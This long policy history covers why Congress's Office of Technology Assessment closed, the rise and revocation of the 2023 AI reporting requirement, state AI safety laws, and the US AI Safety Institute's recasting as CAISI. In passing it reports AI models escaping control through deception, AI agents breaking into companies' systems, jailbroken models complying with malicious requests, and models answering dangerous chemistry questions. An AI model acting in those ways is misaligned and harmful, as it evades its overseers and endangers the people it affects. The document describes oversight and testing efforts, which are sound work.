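In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber asked why OTA had so few protectors, and argued that an expert agency's behaviour depends on whom it serves. A president's advisers answer to one person and gain influence by being loyal. A congressional agency has good reason to be neutral, because it serves rival parties and committees, any of which can damage it if it takes sides.

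In OTA's early years, critics associated it with Senator Edward Kennedy, a founding member of its board, and one journalist wrote in 1980 that its reports always matched his views. Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of controversy as far as he could. By 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

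OTA's neutrality was also a weakness, because no party or committee regarded the agency as its own. Gibbons said in 1995, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Bimber also noted that OTA had a less formal role in policymaking than Congress's other support agencies.

The events of 1995 fit much of this argument. OTA's committed defenders were mostly people who had worked closely with it. Board members from both parties spoke up for the office, but only 31 members of Congress had ever served on the board. The 73 first-term House Republicans had never had reason to use an OTA report.

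The office could also miss important debates because it mainly studied what committees requested. Mack complained that it had never assessed the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. Hollings replied that the committee chairmen had favoured the project and did not want a study.

A more partisan OTA would probably have done no better. Nearly all House Democrats who voted on 22 June already supported the rescue, so the office had few Democratic votes left to gain and would have risked losing its 30 or so Republican supporters.

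The Congressional Budget Office was also neutral, but it was in a much stronger position because Congress needs the office's cost estimates to apply its own budget rules. Right after the vote on OTA, the House debated giving the budget office another $1.1 million, because a new law on costs imposed on the states depended on its estimates. Congress could pass any bill without waiting for an OTA report. OTA's neutrality was therefore less of a problem than its lack of a required role.

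The change of majority best explains why OTA closed in 1995 rather than earlier, and the office's small size and optional role best explain why the new majority chose to close it. OTA's reports were slow, which probably made it easier for members to believe they would not miss the office. It was also harder for the president to defend than an executive agency, because presidents seldom fight Congress over how Congress runs itself.

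### Other targets of the same Congress

The new majority also tried to abolish several agencies in the executive branch.

| Agency | Main work | Budget in 1995 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Technology studies for Congress | $22 million | Closed |
| Bureau of Mines | Mining research and mineral statistics | About $150 million | Abolished; about a third of its programmes moved elsewhere |
| US Geological Survey | Maps, water measurements, earthquakes and minerals | About $570 million | Survived and took over parts of other agencies |
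| Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) | Research on which medical treatments work | About $160 million | Survived with a cut of about a fifth |

The Geological Survey had users who would notice at once if it stopped working. States and cities shared the cost of many of its river gauges and relied on them to warn of floods and manage water supplies. Earthquakes had recently struck Los Angeles and the Japanese city of Kobe, so its hazards research was easy to defend. The survey still dismissed about 500 people from its geology division in 1995, but it later took in the Bureau of Mines' mineral statisticians.

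In 1994 the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research issued guidelines on back pain that found little evidence for some common operations. Back surgeons attacked the guidelines and lobbied Congress to eliminate the agency, which some Republicans already associated with President Clinton's failed health reform. The House budget plan proposed to close it. Medical and research organisations defended it, with help from a few Republican legislators, and Congress cut its budget instead. The agency then stopped writing clinical guidelines. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping "policy" from its name.

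AHCPR therefore survived partly by giving up its most controversial work, a mild form of repurposing. OTA had already made itself as uncontroversial as it could, so it could concede little more to its opponents beyond accepting a smaller budget.

The Bureau of Mines served mining companies and had seven times OTA's budget, yet it closed, so having an industry as a client does not guarantee survival. Its health and safety research continued, first at the Department of Energy and then at a federal institute for workplace safety. Congress may have kept that research because miners and their unions had an obvious interest in it. But four agencies are too few to separate the effect of outside support from the effects of size, mission and other differences.

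### What replaced OTA

OTA's staff preserved its reports by putting them on CD-ROM and placing copies with universities and the National Academy of Sciences. Houghton listed eight European governments and institutions that had copied or adapted the OTA model. They included Britain and Germany, whose parliamentary technology offices continued operating after OTA closed.

It took much longer for anyone in Washington to take over the work the office would have gone on to do. Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon returned to their earlier level. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. GAO chose to study the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and published its assessment in November 2002.

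Supporters of OTA also tried to restore something closer to the original. In 2004 Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, proposed an amendment to fund the rebuilding of some of the lost capacity. The House rejected it by 252 to 115, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). In the 2008 budget Congress gave GAO $2.5 million for technology assessments. The Senate committee had recommended a permanent role for GAO and said Congress could not afford a separate body.

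The best chance of reviving the original office came in 2019, after Democrats had regained the House. The 1972 act was still in force, so they needed only an appropriation and new appointments to the board and advisory council. The House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final spending law for 2020 left the money out.

That autumn the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises governments, published a study of Congress's need for scientific advice, which Congress had ordered. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office for a congressional science adviser. Thomas (2019), in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, noted that these recommendations made it harder to win the case for reviving OTA.

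The academy had not assessed whether Congress should bring OTA back. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, told Congress that he did not think reviving it was a terrible idea, but he doubted that a body members had declined to fund for almost 25 years would have lasting support. The panel had a fair point about political risk, but by its reasoning each year without funding became another argument against providing it.

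GAO had meanwhile created a larger team in January 2019, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140, though the team also audits federal science programmes. GAO credits its report on sustainable chemistry with prompting a law on the subject (*The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, Issues in Science and Technology). *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (Washington Monthly, 2023) said OTA's rise and fall had shaped the team, and argued that the team would grow if committees came to rely on it.

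By 2026 Congress had recovered some of OTA's function but not the office itself. It again has in-house staff who study new technologies, and in 2025 they published an assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI. For many years, though, they produced much less than OTA had. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, while OTA issued 51 reports in 1994 alone, some of them shorter background papers.

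GAO has no equivalent of OTA's evenly divided board, so members of the two parties no longer jointly approve studies and review the results. Congress also has fewer people to use such reports. Committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, according to the National Academy of Public Administration.

OTA still has a statute but no money. As of 2020, GAO's technology assessments were funded without a statute of their own. Congress had asked for them in the reports that accompany its spending bills. GAO's team is safer than OTA in one respect, since GAO also performs audits that Congress needs, but cuts to GAO could also affect the team. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half, but Congress kept it at about $812 million.

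## The Commerce reporting requirement and the repeal of the 2023 executive order

The Commerce Department's reporting requirement for AI developers had less legal protection than the EPA or the OTA because it came from an executive order. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS, the department's export-control agency, had proposed a rule to require regular reports but had not finalized it. Some of the order's other products continued under Trump, and California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

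### What the order required

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first was companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

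These companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response

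The second group was anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

A president normally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. Deliberately refusing to answer is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, noted that the order relied on this defence law while also addressing discrimination and job losses. Critics of the order argued that Congress had passed the act to secure military supplies, not to supervise the safety of commercial software.

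### The thresholds

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order relied on the amount of computing used to train it. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

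Researchers often estimate the computing used to train a language model with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The Biden administration set the threshold above the level of the models that existed in 2023 so that it would apply to the next generation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 4.6×10^26 operations, or 4.6 times the threshold.

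A computing cluster had to be reported if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections between its machines. At 16-bit precision, that is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard chip for training AI in 2023. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a month is more realistic. A company able to train a reportable model in a few weeks would therefore usually own or rent a reportable cluster.

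### The proposed rule

BIS began collecting information before there was a rule. On 26 January 2024, just inside the 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. Major AI developers and providers of computing power had answered by the time the rule appeared, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

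The proposed rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September, would have turned this single survey into a regular process:

1. Four times a year, a company emails BIS if it has started, or plans within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or the acquisition of a large cluster.
2. BIS sends the company questions on the subjects that the order listed.
3. The company has 30 days to answer. If its answers are incomplete, it has 14 days to correct them, and it has seven days to answer any later request for clarification.
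4. Once the company has nothing new to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it can stop.

BIS raised the minimum connection speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two sites. It left biological models to a separate survey.

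BIS presented the reports mainly as a study of the defence industry so that they would fit the Defense Production Act. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI models, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build the most advanced ones, and whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. BIS also wanted to know which dangerous capabilities the companies had found, because foreign adversaries might use or steal the models.

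The rule would have put little burden on companies. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large, and that they would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. BIS had to keep the answers confidential.

BIS asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should store the sensitive information, and whether the thresholds were right. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The amount of computing used in training is indeed an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a small model trained on the wrong data may be more dangerous than a large one.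 But BIS wanted six months' notice, and a company knows how much computing it plans to use before training starts, while it can measure the model's capabilities only afterwards.

Comments on the rule closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of government. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) shows that in late December the rule was still at the final-rule stage of Commerce's regulatory agenda, the list of rules the department is working on. BIS does not appear to have explained why it did not finish the rule.

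Lack of time is probably part of the explanation. BIS had taken more than ten months to write the proposal, and between the end of the comment period and the inauguration it issued several major rules on exports of advanced chips. It had already collected a first set of answers through its survey, which made the reporting rule less urgent. Officials also knew after the November election that the incoming administration would be hostile to the rule, since the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order.

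### What revocation ended

The order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Executive Order 14148 also revoked dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda.

The repeal immediately ended the president's instructions to the departments. Commerce no longer had to require reports from developers or cluster owners, and the 10^26 threshold no longer triggered any federal reporting. However, many of the order's instructions had deadlines of 90 to 270 days, so by January 2025 agencies had already published much of the guidance and many of the studies it asked for. The repeal mainly affected work that was supposed to continue, most clearly the reports.

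Trump could not withdraw the information that companies had already given, and the confidentiality rules of the Defense Production Act still protected it. Revoking the order also did not cancel what agencies had done under it, so each action needed its own decision. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy.

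BIS also kept its authority to survey industry, which comes from the 1950 act and an order President Obama signed in 2012. Trump's revocation affected neither. After January 2025 BIS was no longer under any instruction to survey AI companies, but it could still send them another mandatory survey without a new order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

The proposed rule was not part of the order, so the revocation did not end it. In September 2025, almost eight months after the revocation, the Trump administration's regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the final-rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This probably reflects an outdated list rather than a plan to finish the rule, since the rule's text still relied on the revoked order.

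There is no clear public evidence that BIS has since finished the rule or formally withdrawn it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarises Commerce's 2026 agenda and does not list the reporting rule as pending, completed or withdrawn, but it covers only rules that affect international trade. Whether the rule was withdrawn or left pending makes little practical difference, because a proposed rule obliges nobody to do anything. A later administration that wanted the reports would probably have to propose the rule again, with a new legal citation and new thresholds.

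### Would a final rule have lasted?

The AI diffusion rule shows what might have happened if BIS had finished the reporting requirement in time. BIS issued the diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the handover, to control the global spread of advanced AI chips. It placed countries in three tiers. Most were in the second, which had caps on the number of chips they could buy, although the caps could rise if buyers met security and reporting standards. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy none. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, using a computing threshold as Biden's order had done.

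BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, a form that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Commerce said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries in the second tier. It promised to publish a regulation to formalize the rescission.

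A year later, Commerce had not rescinded the rule. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. One version of the May 2025 announcement said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and another said that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process, and GAO was not aware of any further steps.

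GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. It compared the decision with a press statement by the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, announcing that certain credit unions no longer had to report their overdraft fee income. The credit union case is even closer to the AI case because the agency dropped a reporting duty without first going through the usual steps to repeal it. GAO objected in both cases, but its opinions do not bind the agencies.

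Replacing the diffusion rule has been slow too. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In July, BIS said it was still working on an export control plan for AI technology (MLex, 2026).

A final reporting rule would probably have ended the same way. If BIS had finished it in December 2024, the first notifications would have been due on 15 January 2025 and the second on 15 April, so the government might have received one or two rounds before officials told companies to stop. Outsiders would have struggled to restart the reports through the courts, because the Defense Production Act has no equivalent of the citizen suits that environmental groups bring against the EPA.

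The two rules also had different opponents. Nvidia publicly attacked the diffusion rule, which limited its sales in most of the world, and foreign governments disliked it too. The reporting rule affected at most 15 companies and did not limit what they could sell, so the new administration would have faced less pressure to drop it. Since no company's business depended on the reports, there would also have been little pressure to keep the rule.

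Congress could have done more lasting damage, because the Congressional Review Act bars agencies from reissuing a rule that Congress has cancelled. The new Congress could cancel rules issued from about August 2024 onwards, and BIS did not propose its reporting rule until September, so any final version would have been exposed. That risk gives some support to leaving the rule unfinished. Yet Congress did not cancel the diffusion rule, perhaps because Commerce had already stopped enforcing it. If Commerce had issued the reporting rule and then ignored it, the rule would have remained law, and a later government could have enforced it without writing a new one.

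### The order's other products

Three of the other products of Biden's order had much the same political history as the reporting requirement. No statute required them to continue in the same form, and Trump inherited them all on the same day.

| Product | Legal basis | What it did | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirement | Order, using the Defense Production Act | Required information from a few large companies | Duty ended; rule left unfinished |
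| Agency chief AI officers | Order and guidance from the White House budget office | Put one senior official in charge of each agency's use of AI | New guidance kept the posts and stressed faster adoption |
| AI Safety and Security Board, Department of Homeland Security | Order, using the department's power to form advisory committees | Advised on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and transport | Department dismissed the members |
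| National AI Research Resource pilot | Order, after planning that Congress had required in 2020 | Gave researchers computing power, data and software | Continued; House committee backed codification |

The chief AI officers survived because the new government had a use for them. Trump wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, and each agency already had an official who knew its systems and could be told to remove obstacles. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance but told agencies to keep the position. The position was only mildly repurposed, since the officers still had to manage the risks of some uses of AI.

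The Homeland Security board had more prominent members than any of the others, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. In November 2024 it helped the department publish a framework on who should be responsible for what when AI is used in critical infrastructure. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, so the board's end is weak evidence of hostility to AI safety in particular. Few people had a reason to object, since the department could work without the advice and the executives had other ways to reach the White House.

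The research resource had a larger group of supporters. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and technology companies, and universities used it for projects they could not otherwise afford. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 supported making the resource permanent. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 to write it into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, said he worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

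The committee's vote did not codify the resource, and codification would not guarantee it any money, as the OTA's loss of funding showed. Still, the vote shows that a programme launched by a revoked order can become much less associated with the president who issued it. It helped that Congress had already asked for a plan in a 2020 act, which became law at the end of Trump's first term, so Republicans did not have to regard the resource as Biden's.

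These four cases share two of the factors in Lewis's statistics, the founding president and the hostile successor, and differ only slightly in legal form. Their outcomes depended more on what each provided and to whom. The research resource gave something valuable to universities in many states, and the officers were useful to the new administration itself. The reporting requirement gave information to officials and placed a small burden on companies, so its benefits depended on whether the people in office wanted the information.

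Four cases are too few to prove this, and the reporting requirement also differed from the others because it was the only one that imposed duties on private companies. Republicans had campaigned against regulation of AI more than against government support for it, so the requirement might have ended even if it had attracted more defenders.

### Reporting under state laws

Part of the requirement's function has continued in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's order. All of them must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

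New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also includes reporting requirements. Because the largest developers sell their models nationwide, a law in one big state can affect nearly all of them.

California's duties overlap only partly with those that BIS proposed.

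| Information | Order and proposed federal rule | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Notice up to six months ahead | No advance notice |
| Large computing clusters | Existence, location and power | Nothing |
| Security of model weights | Detailed, confidential answers | General description in a published framework |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Results to BIS | Published summaries; regular summaries to the state on risks from models in internal use |
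| Safety incidents | No fixed deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The state law is better in some respects. The public can read the frameworks and compare them with what companies do, whereas BIS would have kept companies' answers secret. California also protects employees who report dangers, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

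But no state can easily use the information as BIS intended. A federal agency can compare a company's test results with classified intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and warn the defence department before a new model exists, whereas a state emergency office usually hears about an incident after it has happened. State laws also leave the federal government without a complete list of the largest clusters.

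The administration has tried to limit these laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). Trump was therefore willing to consider federal reporting to replace the states' rules, less than a year after he ended Biden's reporting requirement.

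An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. State laws have a protection that Biden's order lacked, because a new president does not control the legislatures that passed them.

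Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models relies on voluntary cooperation, but Congress may restore mandatory federal reporting. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked together on the FRONTIER Act, a bill to combine federal safety rules for the most advanced models with limits on state laws. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began to rewrite it, and she may proceed without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to report more safety incidents and to disclose when they use AI systems to help build new models. Such a law would give federal reporting the statutory basis it lacked in 2025, but Trump could veto it.

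## A new name and a new mission: the US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute was as vulnerable as the reporting requirement when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. It had no basis in statute, and part of its work came from the executive order he revoked on his first day. Yet his administration kept the institute, renamed it twice and gave it a narrower mission. In late 2026 it is still part of NIST and works on testing advanced AI models, but it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing assessments of particular models.

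### The institute before 2025

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute in November 2023, while Britain was hosting the first international summit on AI safety. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden AI Safety Institute to create new innovation centre* (2025) describes its task as creating measures that businesses could use to test AI systems before release, in line with Biden's order.

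Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, became head of AI safety. The institute formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help it develop tests. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute that year.

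The institute could not demand access to a model, so it depended on agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. With its British counterpart, it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI, and published the results that November and December. It also set up a task force with defence, energy and homeland security officials to study how models might threaten national security.

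### Departures and a new mission

Kelly left in February 2025, but Christiano stayed. NIST was reportedly preparing to dismiss up to 500 recently hired employees, which would have hit the institute especially hard because it was little more than a year old. NIST dismissed far fewer. That June, CIO Dive noted that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff had raised concerns about NIST's capacity.

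NIST also rewrote its agreement with the consortium's members. It removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added a request that members help reduce "ideological bias".

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out its new mission. The table compares that mission with how the institute described its work in 2023 and 2024.

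| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Model testing | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Look for backdoors and foreign influence; compare them with American models |
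| Standards | Safety, security, testing and labelling of AI-generated content | Security, through voluntary standards |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with other countries' institutes on the science of safety | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |

The institute's work changed less than its name. FedScoop noted that CAISI would continue to evaluate models and to serve as industry's main contact in the government. The second role came from a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. Lutnick's statement therefore preserved part of Biden's policy, although he attacked the rest, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

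The largest change was in the institute's work abroad. In San Francisco in November 2024, it had hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. According to the statement seven months later, CAISI was to guard American companies against foreign rules and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" also narrowed the mission, because some dangers that had worried the institute's founders were still hypothetical in 2025. The statement does not mention that a model might escape its operators' control. By October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, CAISI's successor was helping to write federal guidance on such incidents.

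### Why the administration kept it

CAISI could give the new administration information it wanted, especially about China. In its AI plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked the centre to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and alignment with the Communist Party's positions. That autumn CAISI published a comparison of models from China's DeepSeek with leading American ones. When testers used a common technique to get around the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This finding supported the administration's case that other countries should buy American AI.

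Companies supported the centre too. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the centre's emphasis on voluntary testing and urged the administration to work with Congress on its funding, according to CIO Dive. In April 2026, 26 organisations asked the House spending committee for more money for NIST and CAISI in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. The signatories included the software company Workday, two universities and several AI safety groups.

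Developers have practical reasons to want such a centre. It can test their models for weaknesses that are hard to study without government expertise, such as whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon. It also cannot punish them for what it finds, so working with it is less risky than working with a regulator.

The centre's position inside NIST made it easier to keep. NIST has set measurement standards for over a century and has no general power to regulate industry, so Republicans could keep the centre without accepting Biden's view of regulation. The centre was also cheap. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, according to the April letter, and CAISI's $10 million was about 0.5 percent of that. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre should focus on standards because NIST is good at them (MeriTalk).

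The most important of these reasons was probably that the administration had its own use for the centre. Industry support did not save the Homeland Security department's AI board, although several of the field's best-known executives sat on it. The reporting requirement also came from the Commerce Department, but it imposed duties on companies and gave officials information they had not asked for. CAISI's work was voluntary, and the new government could direct it towards its own priorities. These cases do not show which of those two advantages mattered more.

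### Three directors in 2026

CAISI's position weakened in 2026, while more politicians were becoming interested in AI risk. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director. The White House had him removed after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned within months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

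Congress appropriated $10 million for the centre, the same as in 2024, although developers were releasing more models and the models could do far more. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology, so Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. Britain's institute has several times as much.

By May 2026 xAI, Google and Microsoft had also agreed to let CAISI test their models. But that month the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explaining why.

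The centre had little influence over the most important decisions about the models it tested. The Commerce Department used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. But Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a struggle among senior officials, business leaders and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The companies' safety reports on these models listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI.

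Some of this account relies on anonymous sources, and Transformer's main funder also pays for a lot of AI safety work. But the changes of director are undisputed, and they alone would make it hard for a small unit to win arguments with cabinet members.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a voluntary system for the government to examine models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The system works as follows:

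1. The government develops classified tests of cyber capabilities and sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
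4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

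An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) report in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House withdrew it after technology executives had gathered for the signing ceremony. Cooper and colleagues see the shorter period as a response to fears in the White House and the industry of opening the way to regulation.

The choice of the NSA mattered more for CAISI than the number of days. The order required the responsible departments to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, on the system's design. But it gave the central decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and did not mention CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray called this a significant institutional choice and noted that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets a classified threshold. The public also cannot comment on the threshold, though it can usually comment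 on NIST's standards.

There are sensible reasons to involve the NSA. It knows more than NIST about how foreign governments attack computer networks, and publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers. The 2025 mission statement had already limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations. Cooper and colleagues say the order builds in some ways on CAISI's existing agreements. According to CNA, the centre still has a role in the administration's testing framework. But the order gave the most urgent part of frontier testing to an agency whose work is harder for outsiders to check.

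### What the centre stopped publishing

Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

The story opens by saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is broader than the evidence it gives. The centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It continued to publish other work:

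| Date in 2026 | Published work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January | Request for information on the security of AI agents | Public comments invited |
| January | Guidance on automated tests of language models | Draft for comment |
| October | DualChem, a test of risky chemistry knowledge | Published by Scale AI, the centre's partner |
| October | Guidance on incidents during AI training and testing | Issued with two security agencies |
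| November | Guidance on measuring how much AI helps people perform dangerous tasks | Draft for comment |

DualChem is the closest of these to the missing reports. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, tested about 30 advanced models on them. The best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

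A company with a commercial interest in testing produced these results, under a partnership that began in February 2025. The centre helped develop the questions, but DualChem does not replace an official judgement on a particular model. Neither does NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which appeared 16 days after the Associated Press story. The draft covers how to measure the help a model gives, a subject the centre can publish on without embarrassing a developer.

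The centre's output has therefore shifted from findings to methods. Guidance on methods can improve the tests that companies run on their own models, but customers, journalists and members of Congress cannot use it to find out whether a model already on sale is safe. The centre may still give its findings to officials and developers in private, which would preserve part of their value. Outsiders cannot know how often it does so or whether anyone acts on the findings.

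### The second new name

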